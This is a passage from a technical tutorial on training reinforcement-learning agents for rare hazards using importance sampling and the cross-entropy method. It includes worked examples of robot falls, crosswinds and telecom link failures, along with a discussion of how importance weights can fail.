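# Training agents on rare hazards with importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

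## Why rare hazards are hard to learn from, and how biased sampling with reweighting helps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each moment the agent observes a state (for a self-driving car, roughly the positions and speeds of itself and the cars around it) and picks an action, such as braking. It then receives a number, the reward, and observes a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make the actions that came before high returns more likely. Early policies crash often, so engineers do most of the training in a simulator, a program that imitates the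 road or the factory floor and draws starting positions, weather and other people's behaviour at random. The probabilities it normally uses for these draws make up the nominal distribution, written p.

A realistic simulator produces serious hazards as rarely as the real world does. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gives the examples of a failed link in a computer network, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and sudden turmoil in a market. Each of these events is improbable, is not caused by the agent, and has a large effect on the return. The paper leaves out rare events that barely change how good a policy is, since an agent loses little by never seeing them. For events that do matter, engineers make the simulator sample the hazard often, then reweight the results so that the agent still learns for the true frequencies.

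### What rarity costs

Suppose a hazard occurs in one episode in 10,000, and a trainer runs 400 episodes between policy updates, the batch size used in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022). The chance that a batch contains the hazard is 1 − 0.9999^400, or 3.9%, so about 96 updates in 100 carry no information about it. If tailgating saves a little time in every episode without the hazard, each of those updates pushes the policy a little further toward tailgating. Then, about once in 25 batches, one episode ends in an enormous loss and pushes the policy sharply the other way.

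Even estimating the hazard's probability takes many episodes. If the probability is P and the trainer estimates it by counting how often the hazard occurs in N ordinary episodes, the relative error (the estimate's standard deviation divided by P) is √((1 − P)/(N·P)). For P = 1/10,000, a relative error of 10% requires N = 999,900, or about a million episodes. A million episodes contain about 100 hazards on average, and that count typically varies by about 10.

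That is only one standard deviation, which is a weak guarantee. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality to calculate how many samples keep the estimate within a chosen margin with a chosen confidence. For this hazard, with a 10% margin and 95% confidence, this gives 20 million episodes. Chebyshev's inequality is loose, and the usual normal approximation gives about 3.8 million, but both numbers grow in proportion to 1/P. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 1% takes ten billion samples.

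These rates are realistic for current robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) started from a walking policy for a four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure per 2,800 runs, so collecting a hundred failures would take about 280,000 runs. This problem, which the robotics literature calls the curse of rarity, gets worse as training succeeds, because each weakness the trainer repairs leaves fewer failures to find in the next batch.

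Hazards that need a coincidence are even harder to learn from. Suppose a crash requires an unusual scene, which has probability δ, and then an unusual reaction by another driver within that scene, which has probability ε. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting* (2026) shows that the crash has probability δε, so two one-in-a-hundred conditions make a one-in-ten-thousand hazard. A more accurate model of the other driver does not make the unusual scene more common, so someone has to choose the scenes.

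### What the trainer can bias

The trainer replaces the nominal distribution with a proposal distribution, q, that makes hazards more frequent. The trainer can make this change in three places in the simulator.

The trainer can bias the initial state, since a simulator can start an episode with the car already too close to the truck ahead. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this idea to check a controller. The method draws more starting states from regions where a fitted model predicts failure, and mixes in some from the nominal distribution. The trainer can instead bias the disturbances that arrive during the episode, such as pushes, sensor noise or another driver's decisions. For the four-legged robot, He and colleagues varied the bump or dip in the ground ahead at each step, choosing among 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height.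 The trainer can also alter the dynamics, the probabilities with which one state follows another. Frank and colleagues assume that at each step there is a small chance of jumping to a "rare event" state whatever the agent does. They raise that chance and leave the rest of the simulator unchanged.

The boundaries are not sharp, since a gust of wind is a disturbance if the simulator draws it separately and part of the dynamics if it doesn't. Greenberg and colleagues use the word "context" for whatever part of the environment's randomness the trainer can control. Their simplest example is the hour at which a self-driving car collects its data, which is uniform over the day by default but easy to shift toward the dangerous hours.

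To correct afterwards, trainers need to know p for whichever part they bias. According to a Stanford AI Lab article on testing black-box systems, a model of disturbances can come from expert knowledge or real-world data. In practice, much of the uncertainty comes from this model. If the data understate how often drivers brake hard on a wet road, the correction below will reproduce that error.

### The correction

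Let x stand for the conditions of an episode and f(x) for any quantity whose average the trainer wants, such as the return, an indicator that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, or the suggested change to the policy. The average under the nominal distribution is a sum over all conditions, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) does not change it:

E_p[f] = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = E_q[f · p/q]

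For continuous conditions, an integral replaces the sum. The trainer can therefore use importance sampling, which means drawing from q and multiplying each result by p/q, and still estimate the average under p. The factor p/q is called the importance weight or likelihood ratio. The only requirement is that q gives some probability to every condition where p·f is not zero, because weighting cannot account for conditions that are never sampled.

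Suppose the trainer raises the hazard's frequency from one in 10,000 episodes to one in 10, and the current policy always crashes when it meets the hazard. Each hazard episode now has weight 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and every other episode has weight 0.9999/0.9, about 1.11. A batch of 400 contains about 40 hazard episodes, so the estimated crash rate is 40 × 0.001 / 400 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative error of this estimate is √(9/N) for N episodes, so 900 episodes give the accuracy that previously took a million. Without the weights, this would be uncorrected oversampling, and the agent would optimize a different objective because it would train as if the hazard occurred in one episode in 10.

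In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022), Andral finds the identity's origin in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation. Kahn and the physicist Gerald Goertzel were computing how neutrons and gamma rays get through thick shields. Almost all simulated particles stop inside the shield, and the answer depends on the few that don't. They first called the method quota sampling. The term "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950, and a much-cited paper by Kahn and T. E. Harris followed in 1951. Survey statisticians had apparently been doing something similar for years under another name.

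In reinforcement learning the weight might look impossible to compute, because the probability of an episode depends on hundreds of actions and on the inner workings of the simulator. Written out, the probability of drawing condition x and then seeing a particular sequence of states s and actions a is

p(x) · P(s₀ | x) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, x)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to an action. Under the proposal the expression is the same except that q(x) replaces p(x). The same policy acted in both cases and the same simulator responded to it, so in the ratio every one of those factors cancels, and what remains is p(x)/q(x). Greenberg and colleagues use the weight in this form. When the trainer biases a fresh disturbance u at every step, the weight is the product of the ratios p(uₜ)/q(uₜ) over the episode, each conditional on what has happened so far.

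Because of this cancellation, the simulator can stay a black box as long as the trainer knows how the conditions are drawn. The method also works when the policy's action probabilities can't be calculated. He and colleagues emphasize this because many current robot policies generate actions by gradual denoising and are of that kind. The more familiar use of importance sampling in reinforcement learning does need those probabilities, because the agent learns from data that another policy collected and the weights are ratios of action probabilities. A product of many ratios can still become very large or very small (twenty steps at a ratio of one half give about one in a million). Very large weights can ruin the estimate, as can failure regions that q misses.

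### The ideal proposal, and why nobody can draw from it

Some proposals are much better than others, and theory identifies the best one. To estimate the probability of failure, take the nominal distribution, delete every condition under which the policy succeeds, and rescale what is left:

q_best(x) = p(x) / P_fail if the policy fails under x, and 0 otherwise

Under this proposal, every draw is a failure with weight p/q_best = P_fail, so the estimate has zero variance and a single episode gives the exact answer.

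The formula is circular because it contains P_fail, the number the trainer wants to estimate. Drawing from q_best also requires knowing in advance which conditions defeat the policy, and the simulation is meant to find those conditions. Lam and Meesena describe a second problem, the "curse of circularity", for people who want to improve a policy as well as measure it. The best proposal depends on the final policy, and finding the final policy requires a good proposal.

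Markov chain Monte Carlo partly gets around the first obstacle. Kroese and colleagues point out that this family of methods, which moves through the possible conditions in suitably chosen random steps, can draw approximately from q_best without knowing P_fail. They tried it on a problem with 80 yes-or-no variables and a true probability of about 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. Markov chain Monte Carlo gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸, while a standard adaptive method gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸. However, it has to check at every step whether the new condition is a failure, which is trivial for an algebraic formula but less attractive when each check is a full driving episode.

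Training requires the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. According to He and colleagues, the best proposal q for this purpose is proportional to p(x) times the size of the gradient at x, which differs from q_best. An episode with an unavoidable crash counts fully toward the failure rate but is useless for learning, because no change to the policy could alter the outcome. A near miss, which comes close to failure but ends safely, may be very useful for learning. Proposals that favor failures therefore only approximate the ones a trainer needs, and how well they do so depends on how many of the failures are avoidable.

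### The cross-entropy method

Since nobody can draw from q_best directly, the usual approach is to pick a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and look for the member closest to q_best. In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive scheme that searched for the member with the least variance, but that search is numerically awkward. In 1999 he replaced variance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or cross-entropy, which measures the gap between two distributions. For many common families, the closest member by this measure has a formula. The resulting cross-entropy method reached a wide audience through *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005). In *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*, Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002) argue that the variance and cross-entropy criteria tend to agree as the event gets rarer.

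One obstacle remains. If failures are very rare, an ordinary sample contains none, and there is nothing to fit the new proposal to. The method gets around this by working up to failure through milder trouble. The trainer needs a severity score S, such as how far the robot tilted, and a level L of that score that counts as failure. Then:

1. Set q equal to p.
2. Draw N conditions from q, run an episode under each, and record the severity.
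3. Rank the episodes and keep the worst fraction ρ, typically between 1% and 10%. The mildest severity among them is this round's threshold. If it is beyond L, use L as the threshold and keep every episode that reached it.
4. Refit q to the kept episodes by weighted maximum likelihood. That is, choose the parameters of the new q that make Σ wᵢ log q_new(xᵢ) as large as possible, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) and q is the distribution that produced the sample.
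5. If the threshold was still short of L, go back to step 2 with the new q. Otherwise stop.

When the trainer scores episodes by return, low scores are the bad ones, so the threshold falls each round instead of rising. Step 4 weights the episodes because they were sampled from q, while the target is the bad tail of p. Without the weights, each round would fit the tail of the previous proposal.

For a Gaussian proposal, step 4 computes two weighted averages over the kept episodes. The new mean is m = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ and the new variance is Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)² / Σ wᵢ. These estimate the mean and variance of p restricted to the bad region, which *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021) gives as the optimum for the Gaussian family. With several conditions at once, a covariance matrix replaces the variance.

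In a simple example, a robot falls when the crosswind x exceeds 3.72. Nominally, x follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the probability of a fall is 1 in 10,000. Severity is x, and ρ is 10%. To avoid sampling noise, the numbers below are for an infinitely large sample, an idealisation that *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) uses to analyse the method.

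In round one, q equals p, so all weights are 1. The worst 10% of winds are those above 1.28, and a standard Gaussian restricted to values above 1.28 has mean 1.75 and standard deviation 0.41. The new proposal uses this mean and standard deviation.

In round two the trainer draws from that proposal, whose worst 10% lies above 2.28. The weights now come into play. Plain averages over the kept winds would give a mean of 2.48 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Weighted averages give 2.63 and 0.31, because the narrow proposal undersamples strong winds relative to p and the weights make up for it. The remaining rounds go the same way:

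| Round | Threshold | New mean | New standard deviation | Chance of a fall per episode under the new proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 0.00009% |
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.63 | 0.31 | 0.025% |
| 3 | 3.03 | 3.31 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.89 | 0.23 | 77% |
| 5 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 0.23 | 85% |

After five rounds, a fall has gone from a one-in-10,000 event to the normal outcome. But the first round made falls about a hundred times rarer than under the nominal distribution p, because the refit narrowed the spread faster than it moved the mean. Stopping after that round would have been worse than sampling from p. The narrow final Gaussian q also has a thinner tail than p, so the importance weight p/q grows without limit for extreme winds.

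In this example it is safer to refit only the mean and leave the standard deviation at 1. This takes three rounds instead of five and ends with the same mean of 3.96. About 59% of episodes then end in a fall, no fall has a weight above about 0.001, and about 420 episodes are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%. Finding the proposal takes another few thousand episodes, but the total is still far below a million.

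De Boer and colleagues estimate how often the shortest route across a small network of five roads with random lengths is longer than 2. Ordinary simulation with 100 million samples gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 3%. The cross-entropy method used five rounds of 1,000 samples, raising the threshold from 0.575 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. A last run of 100,000 samples then gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with the same relative error. On the hardware of the time, the cross-entropy method took three seconds and ordinary simulation took nearly two hours. The fitted proposal raised the average length of the first road from 0.25 to 1.69 and of the second from 0.4 to 1.90, but the third only from 0.1 to 0.13. Nobody had to specify which roads mattered, although someone did have to supply the severity score and the list of things that could vary.

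The fraction ρ can determine whether training ever reaches the failure level. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein analyse a severity score equal to the smallest of n independent quantities, so a failure requires all of them to be large at once. In their formulas with five quantities and ρ = 10%, the threshold stalls at about 0.85 times the nominal average, however many rounds the trainer runs. Reaching a failure level of twice the average takes a ρ below about 3.6%. They suggest adjusting ρ and the sample size during the run, since the right value is hard to know beforehand.

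### The other method with the same name

Reinforcement learning papers also use "cross-entropy method" to mean a way of searching for a good policy, in which x is the policy's parameters. The trainer draws many candidate policies, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to them, and repeats until it narrows to a single candidate. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) describes the refit for a Gaussian as an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to those best samples, with no importance weights. De Boer and colleagues explain that the weights drop out because the starting distribution in a search is an arbitrary guess, so there are no true frequencies to preserve.

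The search version of the cross-entropy method quickly fails when used to look for hazards. In the crosswind example, each unweighted round multiplies the spread by 0.41. The mean levels off at 2.98 as the spread shrinks toward zero, so the robot never encounters the wind of 3.72 that knocks it over. Greenberg and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose training conditions and an ordinary gradient method to improve the policy.

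### From measuring a hazard to learning about it

So far the policy has been fixed. During training it changes with every batch, and the conditions in which it fails change too. A proposal fitted earlier may therefore oversample conditions the agent can now handle. One version of the cross-entropy method addresses this by refitting the proposal as the agent trains.

Lam and Meesena show that even good refitting is not always enough. They study optimisation in which the objective is an ordinary average plus a heavily multiplied rare-event term. Their demonstration problem is to find an extreme quantile of a standard Gaussian by stochastic gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Starting from 0, well below the answer, no step size worked, even with a well-designed variance reduction scheme at each step. The smallest made slow progress, a larger one overshot to about 5.4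 and returned slowly, and anything bigger diverged. A sensible step size converged reliably from what they call a safe start, at or beyond the answer, where the rare-event term was already small. Variance reduction was still necessary, since without it the procedure needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable. It is unclear how far this carries over to a driving agent, because their examples are portfolios and image-style classification, not sequential control, but it does suggest that training should begin from a policy that is already fairly cautious.

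### When the average is the wrong target

Importance weights restore the average return under p, but for some purposes the average is the wrong objective. Suppose a fast driving policy earns 10 in 95 episodes out of 100, 0 in four, and −100 in one. Its average is 8.5. A slow policy that always earns 7 has a lower average, though many people would rather ride in a car that uses it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α], where R is the return and q_α is the α-quantile of R. At α = 5%, the fast policy's worst five episodes are one −100 and four zeros, so its CVaR is −20, while the slow policy's is 7. An agent that trains for CVaR therefore picks the slow policy. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average return, and smaller values of α make the agent more averse to risk.

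CVaR gives a rare loss more weight but doesn't make it appear more often in training. A loss of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 episodes lowers the average return by 0.1 and the CVaR at 1% by 10, yet 96% of 400-episode batches don't contain it. The usual training method also wastes most of what it simulates, because it uses only the worst α of each batch. At α = 1%, that is four episodes out of 400. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing directly from this tail, with importance weights, would reduce the variance of the estimated gradient to at most α times its former value. At 1%, that is at least a hundredfold reduction, and training would use all 400 episodes. This tail distribution is a version of the zero-variance proposal, with "return in the worst 1%" in place of "failure", which is why they use the cross-entropy method to approximate it.

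## How importance weights fail: a failure region the proposal never visits

A Gaussian proposal gives every condition some probability, so it always meets the one formal requirement of importance sampling, but a particular kind of failure can still take billions of episodes to appear.

### A robot that falls two ways

Suppose a robot receives one sideways push x per episode, where x is nominally standard normal. The robot falls if x is above 3, a hard push to the right, or below −3.5, an even harder push to the left. It falls to the right with probability 0.00135 and to the left with probability 0.00023, so falls to the left make up 15% of the total probability of 0.00158. The designer has only seen the robot fall to the right, so they sample pushes from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

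This works very well for falls to the right. Half of the sampled pushes now exceed 3, and for these the weight p/q = exp(4.5 − 3x) is at most 0.011. Estimating the probability of a right-hand fall to within 10% (one standard deviation, as before) takes about 340 samples, compared with about 74,000 from the nominal distribution.

A left-hand fall turns up about once in 25 billion samples, and its weight is at least e^15, or about 3.3 million. A single one in a run of 340 samples would push the estimated probability of falling above 9,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because these rare, impossibly large values balance the many runs that come out too low.

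The variance per sample is the integral of p²/q over the failures, minus the square of the true probability. For these two distributions, p²/q equals e^9, about 8,100, times a normal density centred on −3. Right-hand falls begin six standard deviations from that centre and contribute 0.000008 to the integral. Left-hand falls begin half a standard deviation from it and contribute 8,100 × 0.31, or about 2,500. By moving the proposal three units to the right, the designer moved the peak of p²/q three units to the left, near the falls nobody had seen. Estimating the total failure probability to within 10% would take about 100 billion samples from q, compared with 63,000 from p.

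The samples show no sign of this error. A typical run of 340 samples gives an estimate near 0.00135 with a standard error of 10%. A run of 34,000 gives the same estimate with a standard error of 1%, which puts the true value 17 standard errors away. Rerunning with new random seeds gives the same wrong answer.

The effect on training is worse than a 15% error, because the agent never sees the pushes from one side that topple it. If it learns to withstand every push from the other side, the weighted failure rate drops to zero, but the robot still falls once in 4,300 episodes.

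The designer's choice was reasonable. A standard recipe in rare-event simulation, based on a branch of probability called large deviations theory, is to find the most likely way for the event to happen and shift the proposal there. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where this recipe provably does badly. As the event gets rarer, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling in some cases and grows in others, and in some cases it is infinite. In all of these cases the event can happen in more than one way. Glasserman and Wang fixed the problem by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways.

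### Mixing in ordinary samples, or a second proposal

A designer who suspects that the proposal misses a failure region, but doesn't know where it is, can use a defensive mixture. Each push comes from p with probability 10% and from the shifted normal otherwise, so q is at least 0.1p everywhere and no weight can exceed 10.

This does not speed up the estimate. Left-hand falls now come only from the 10% of ordinary samples, about one per 43,000 pushes. Reaching 10% accuracy takes about 93,000 samples, 50% more than plain sampling needs, because nine samples in ten go to a region that already took few samples to estimate.

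It does allow honest error bars. The usual standard error is still misleading in a short run, since fewer than 1% of 340-sample runs contain a left-hand fall. But a known cap W on the weights makes it possible to prove a bound that holds for any run length. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives one: with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

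average + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where the average and the variance V are those of the weighted samples. With W = 10 and 95% confidence, 340 samples put the robot's failure probability below 26%, which is true and nearly useless. At 93,000 samples the bound is about 0.3%, roughly twice the real figure. The original proposal has no cap, so the designer can't compute such a bound for it at all.

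Mixing in the nominal distribution gives up some variance reduction when the fitted proposal was already good. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, measured this loss on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and a failure probability of 4.8 in a million. A proposal with a 10% nominal share reduced variance by a factor of about 1,700 compared with plain sampling, and raising the share to 50% lowered that factor to about 830. A comparable proposal that controlled its tails in another way, described below, reduced variance by a factor of about 29,500.

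Once someone finds the left-hand falls, sampling half the pushes from a normal centred on 3 and half from one centred on −3.5 gives 10% accuracy with only about 560 samples.

| Proposal for the robot's pushes | Left-hand falls per sample | Samples for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | 1 in 4,300 | 63,000 |
| Normal at 3 | 1 in 25 billion | 100 billion (looks like 340) |
| 90% normal at 3, 10% nominal | 1 in 43,000 | 93,000 |
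| One wide normal, mean 2.25, standard deviation 2.5 | 1 in 92 | 1,150 |
| Half normal at 3, half normal at −3.5 | 1 in 4 | 560 |
| The same two at 45% each, 10% nominal | 2 in 9 | 630 |

The wide normal is the single Gaussian closest to the ideal proposal, the one the cross-entropy method would aim for if it had found both regions. A cautious designer should probably use the proposal in the last row, since it takes 70 more samples but protects against a third way of falling.

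*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a simulated pendulum. A fixed controller tries to keep the pendulum upright for 20 time steps while random torques disturb it, and the pendulum can fall left or right. With continuous torques, the controller fails about twice in 100,000 episodes. The method uses a cross-entropy update to train a neural network that chooses the distribution of the next torque from the pendulum's current state. Over ten trials of 50,000 episodes, a single network underestimated the failure rate by 51% on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. It had usually found the failures on one side and missed those on the other. Without the true rate, which came from five million ordinary episodes, such close agreement between trials would look like solid evidence that the estimate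 was right.

With two networks, the average error shrank to −4%, though individual trials varied more. Corso and colleagues assign each sampled episode to the network that makes it most probable and update each network only on its own episodes, so one specialises in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. They weight each episode by p divided by the average of its probabilities under the two proposals. This provably gives lower variance than dividing by its probability under the proposal that produced it.

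They also tried mixing the nominal distribution into the proposal and found no improvement. At two failures per 100,000 episodes, a full budget of 50,000 ordinary episodes would contain about one failure. The defensive mixture limits the damage from large weights, but it seldom finds failures that ordinary sampling would miss.

### Long episodes

The weights can also fail when q covers everything. Suppose the robot receives a push at each of 60 steps, each nominally standard normal, and the proposal shifts the mean of every push by 0.5. This is a mild change at any single step, where a push u has weight exp(0.125 − 0.5u), usually between 0.4 and 3. The episode's weight is the product of all 60 step weights.

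The average squared weight of one step under q is exp(0.5²) = e^0.25, about 1.28. The steps are independent, so the averages multiply, and the average squared weight of the 60-step episode is e^(0.25 × 60) = e^15. The variance of the episode's weight is therefore about 3.3 million, though its average is still exactly 1. Doubling the episode to 120 steps would raise the average squared weight to e^30.

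The typical episode has a weight of e^−7.5, or 0.0006, and only about 3% of episodes have a weight above 1. About one episode in 19,000 has a weight above 1,800, and these episodes carry half of the total weight. A batch of 400 will almost never contain one, so the weighted average return in most batches is near zero regardless of the policy.

Whether this matters depends on what the trainer is averaging. Suppose the robot falls when its 60 pushes add up to more than 30, which happens about five times in 100,000 episodes under the nominal distribution. The weight depends only on that sum, and every episode that ends in a fall has a weight below 0.0006, so about 440 episodes are enough to estimate the failure probability to 10% accuracy. The enormous weights all belong to episodes without a fall, which the proposal rarely samples. Those episodes also contribute to the gradient of the average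 return, so the same proposal is useless for estimating it.

A defensive mixture fixes this only if the trainer applies it to whole episodes. Running one episode in ten entirely under p caps the episode's weight at 10. If the trainer instead mixes 10% of p into the distribution for each push, each factor is capped at 10, but the cap on their product over 60 pushes is 10^60.

Another solution is to avoid multiplying the per-step weights together. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, keep a running estimate v(s) of the probability of failure from each state s. After each step, they move v(s) toward that step's weight times the estimate for the next state. Each update uses only one step's weight, and they set a minimum on the proposal's probabilities to keep that weight bounded. In a small grid world with a moving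 patch of lava, where the trained agent failed about four times in a thousand, their estimates settled after about 8,900 time steps, against 78,300 for ordinary sampling. The improvement is modest, and the grid had few states to estimate. For larger problems they use learned approximations of v, which introduce their own errors.

### Effective sample size and clipping

Trainers usually check for bad weights with the effective sample size,

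(Σw)² / Σw²

which equals N when all N weights are the same and falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. In the 60-step example its theoretical value is N/e^15, so a million episodes are worth less than one. With a 10% defensive mixture over whole episodes it is at least about a tenth of N, which is the clearest argument for using one.

The effective sample size is calculated only from the weights of samples that were drawn. In the first robot example, 340 samples contain about 170 falls to the right, and the effective sample size over those falls is about 78. That looks healthy, but it would look the same if falls to the left, which were never sampled, made up 90% of the true risk.

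Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the observed variance has the same defect. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the observed variance will very probably be below it, whatever p and q are. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. In a more practical example, they simulate 100 flips of a fair coin and reweight them to draw conclusions about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which is in effect a 100-step episode with a small bias at each step. Up to a million samples, the observed standard deviation stayed small while the actual error was much larger.

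They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, and trusting the result if that share averages below, say, 1% over repeated runs. This worked better in the coin example, but they also give a case where it fails. A million conditions are equally likely under q, while p puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until that condition comes up, every weight is exactly one half, so the largest weight has a tiny share, the observed variance is zero and the effective sample size equals the number of samples.

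A simple check would catch that case, because the weights should average 1 and there they average one half. It would not catch a proposal that misses the robot's left-hand falls, since that lowers the average by only 0.0002. Checks on the weights work well when q neglects common conditions, but they are almost useless when it neglects rare ones, which are the reason for using importance sampling here.

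Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of samples importance sampling needs is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and q. For a failure probability, the target is the ideal proposal. For the 60-step episodes, where the target is p itself, the divergence is 7.5, which suggests about 1,800 episodes, far fewer than the variance implies. But the log weights in that example vary by about 3.9 either way, so the real requirement could easily be 50 times higher.

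For the robot with two ways to fall, the same rule gives 67 samples, which is far too few. The divergence is an average of logarithms, and the unseen falls to the left get only 15% of the weight in that average. The theorem has an error term for cases where the logarithm is far from its mean, which matters here because the logarithm is around 1 for falls to the right and 22 for falls to the left.

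Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rule with an exact condition. It uses a ratio for each failure, which is how many times more likely that failure is under the ideal proposal than under q. The estimate converges if and only if the number of samples becomes much larger than this ratio for practically all failures, weighted by how often they would occur in the world. For the robot's falls to the left, the ratio starts at about two billion. A designer can calculate it only for failures that someone already knows about.

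When the weights are too large, trainers often clip them, replacing w with the smaller of w and some limit c. In the 60-step example, a limit of 10 cuts the variance of the weights from 3.3 million to about 0.85 and their average from 1 to 0.15. Clipping lowers the weights of uneventful episodes but leaves the tiny weights of falls unchanged. If the trainer then rescales the weights to average 1, the agent learns as if falls were about seven times as common as they are. That distortion may be acceptable, and it is milder than that of uncorrected oversampling, which would make falls about 9,000 times too common. Greenberg and colleagues clip their weights in the maze experiments described in a later section, and also draw some reference episodes from p.

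Clipping doesn't help with a failure region that q never visits. In the one-push example, clipping removes the rare, huge weight that made the estimate unbiased, so the expected estimate becomes 0.00135, which is wrong.

### Proposals that fit too tightly

The cross-entropy method can itself create a coverage problem, even around a region it has found, as the narrow Gaussian in the crosswind example showed. Lorek and colleagues explain when such a fit gives the weighted estimate infinite variance. For a standard normal p and a Gaussian q with mean m and variance σ², p²/q is proportional to exp(−x² + (x − m)²/(2σ²)). If σ² is below one half, the second term eventually outgrows the first, and the estimate's variance is infinite over any failure region that extends to infinity. Their example is the event that a standard normal exceeds 4, for which the best-fitting Gaussian has a variance of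 0.047. The crosswind proposal, with a variance of 0.05, had the same problem.

Beh and colleagues find that when the failure region has a flat boundary, the best-fitting Gaussian gives a consistent estimate with far fewer samples than plain sampling, however rare the failure. But because its weights have such heavy tails, they conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work. This matters little if you can't draw enough plain samples to see a failure.

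Lorek and colleagues' remedy is to force every Gaussian in the proposal to keep more than half the nominal variance in every direction. This guarantees a finite variance when p is Gaussian, but that variance can still be very large. One of their tests has 100 independent disturbances, and failure means that a particular weighted sum of them exceeds 3.5 standard deviations. The true probability is 0.00023, the same as for the robot's falls to the left. They fitted a mixture of 16 Gaussians with the adaptive cross-entropy method, respecting the variance floor, and used it to make 20 estimates from 100,000 samples each. The estimates ranged from 0.000000002 to 0.0008 and averaged about a sixth of the true probability.

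Only one of the 100 directions matters in that problem, but the method doesn't know which, and each Gaussian has about 5,000 variances and covariances to estimate. Gaussian mixtures can still represent a good proposal for this problem. When they fitted mixtures with the same floor by minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, from q to the ideal proposal, the estimates were within about 1% of the truth. Corso and colleagues also report that their method failed in early experiments with many simultaneous disturbances. A self-driving simulator has at least that many, so a trainer who refits a proposal over all of them from a few hundred episodes should expect similar problems.

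### What the designer must know in advance

Before the first episode, all of these methods require someone to supply the variables that can go wrong, their nominal probabilities, a family of distributions for the proposal, and a test for failure.

The choice of variables limits which hazards a proposal can produce. Corso and colleagues describe an earlier study of a self-driving car in which the variables were a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. No proposal over those variables can produce a burst tyre. The section on Go programs and driverless cars covers the separate problem of hazards that the simulator cannot generate.

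Errors in the nominal probabilities cause errors in the weighted estimate. If the robot's pushes have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the assumed 1, the robot falls 2.5 times as often as estimated.

The proposal family must be able to cover all the failure regions at once, and a single bell curve with a fixed width can't do that for the robot. The family must also allow a shift in the right direction. A formula derived by Beh and colleagues implies that an error in direction alone multiplies the required sample size by roughly exp(m² sin²θ / 2), where θ is the angle between the proposal's shift and the direction that really causes failure, and m is the average distance of failures along that direction. For a threshold of 3 standard deviations, an error of 30 degrees multiplies the sample size by about 4, and an error of 60 degrees by about 57.

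A simulator can usually detect whether the robot fell, but the severity score that guides the cross-entropy method is harder to get right, because a poorly chosen score can make the method miss a failure region. If the score is how far the robot leans to the right, every round keeps the pushes to the right and moves the proposal further from the falls to the left. If the score is how close the robot came to falling on either side, the worst 10% in the first round include pushes in both directions, and with large enough samples the procedure ends at the wide normal in the table above.

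## A telecom network trained on link failures of known probability

A designer can easily list what can go wrong in a telecom network, how likely it is and how to test for it. The hazard is a cut cable, which the simulator can detect, and operators can estimate the frequency of cuts from past failures. The designer still doesn't know how much cuts harm the network in the long run, or how often the simulator should cut cables to measure that harm accurately. Frank and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns both at once.

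### Normal dynamics and failure dynamics

Their model splits the simulator in two. From state s, with probability 1 − ε(s), the next state s′ comes from the normal dynamics f, which depend on the agent's action a. With the small probability ε(s), it comes from the failure dynamics g, which don't:

p = (1 − ε) · f + ε · g

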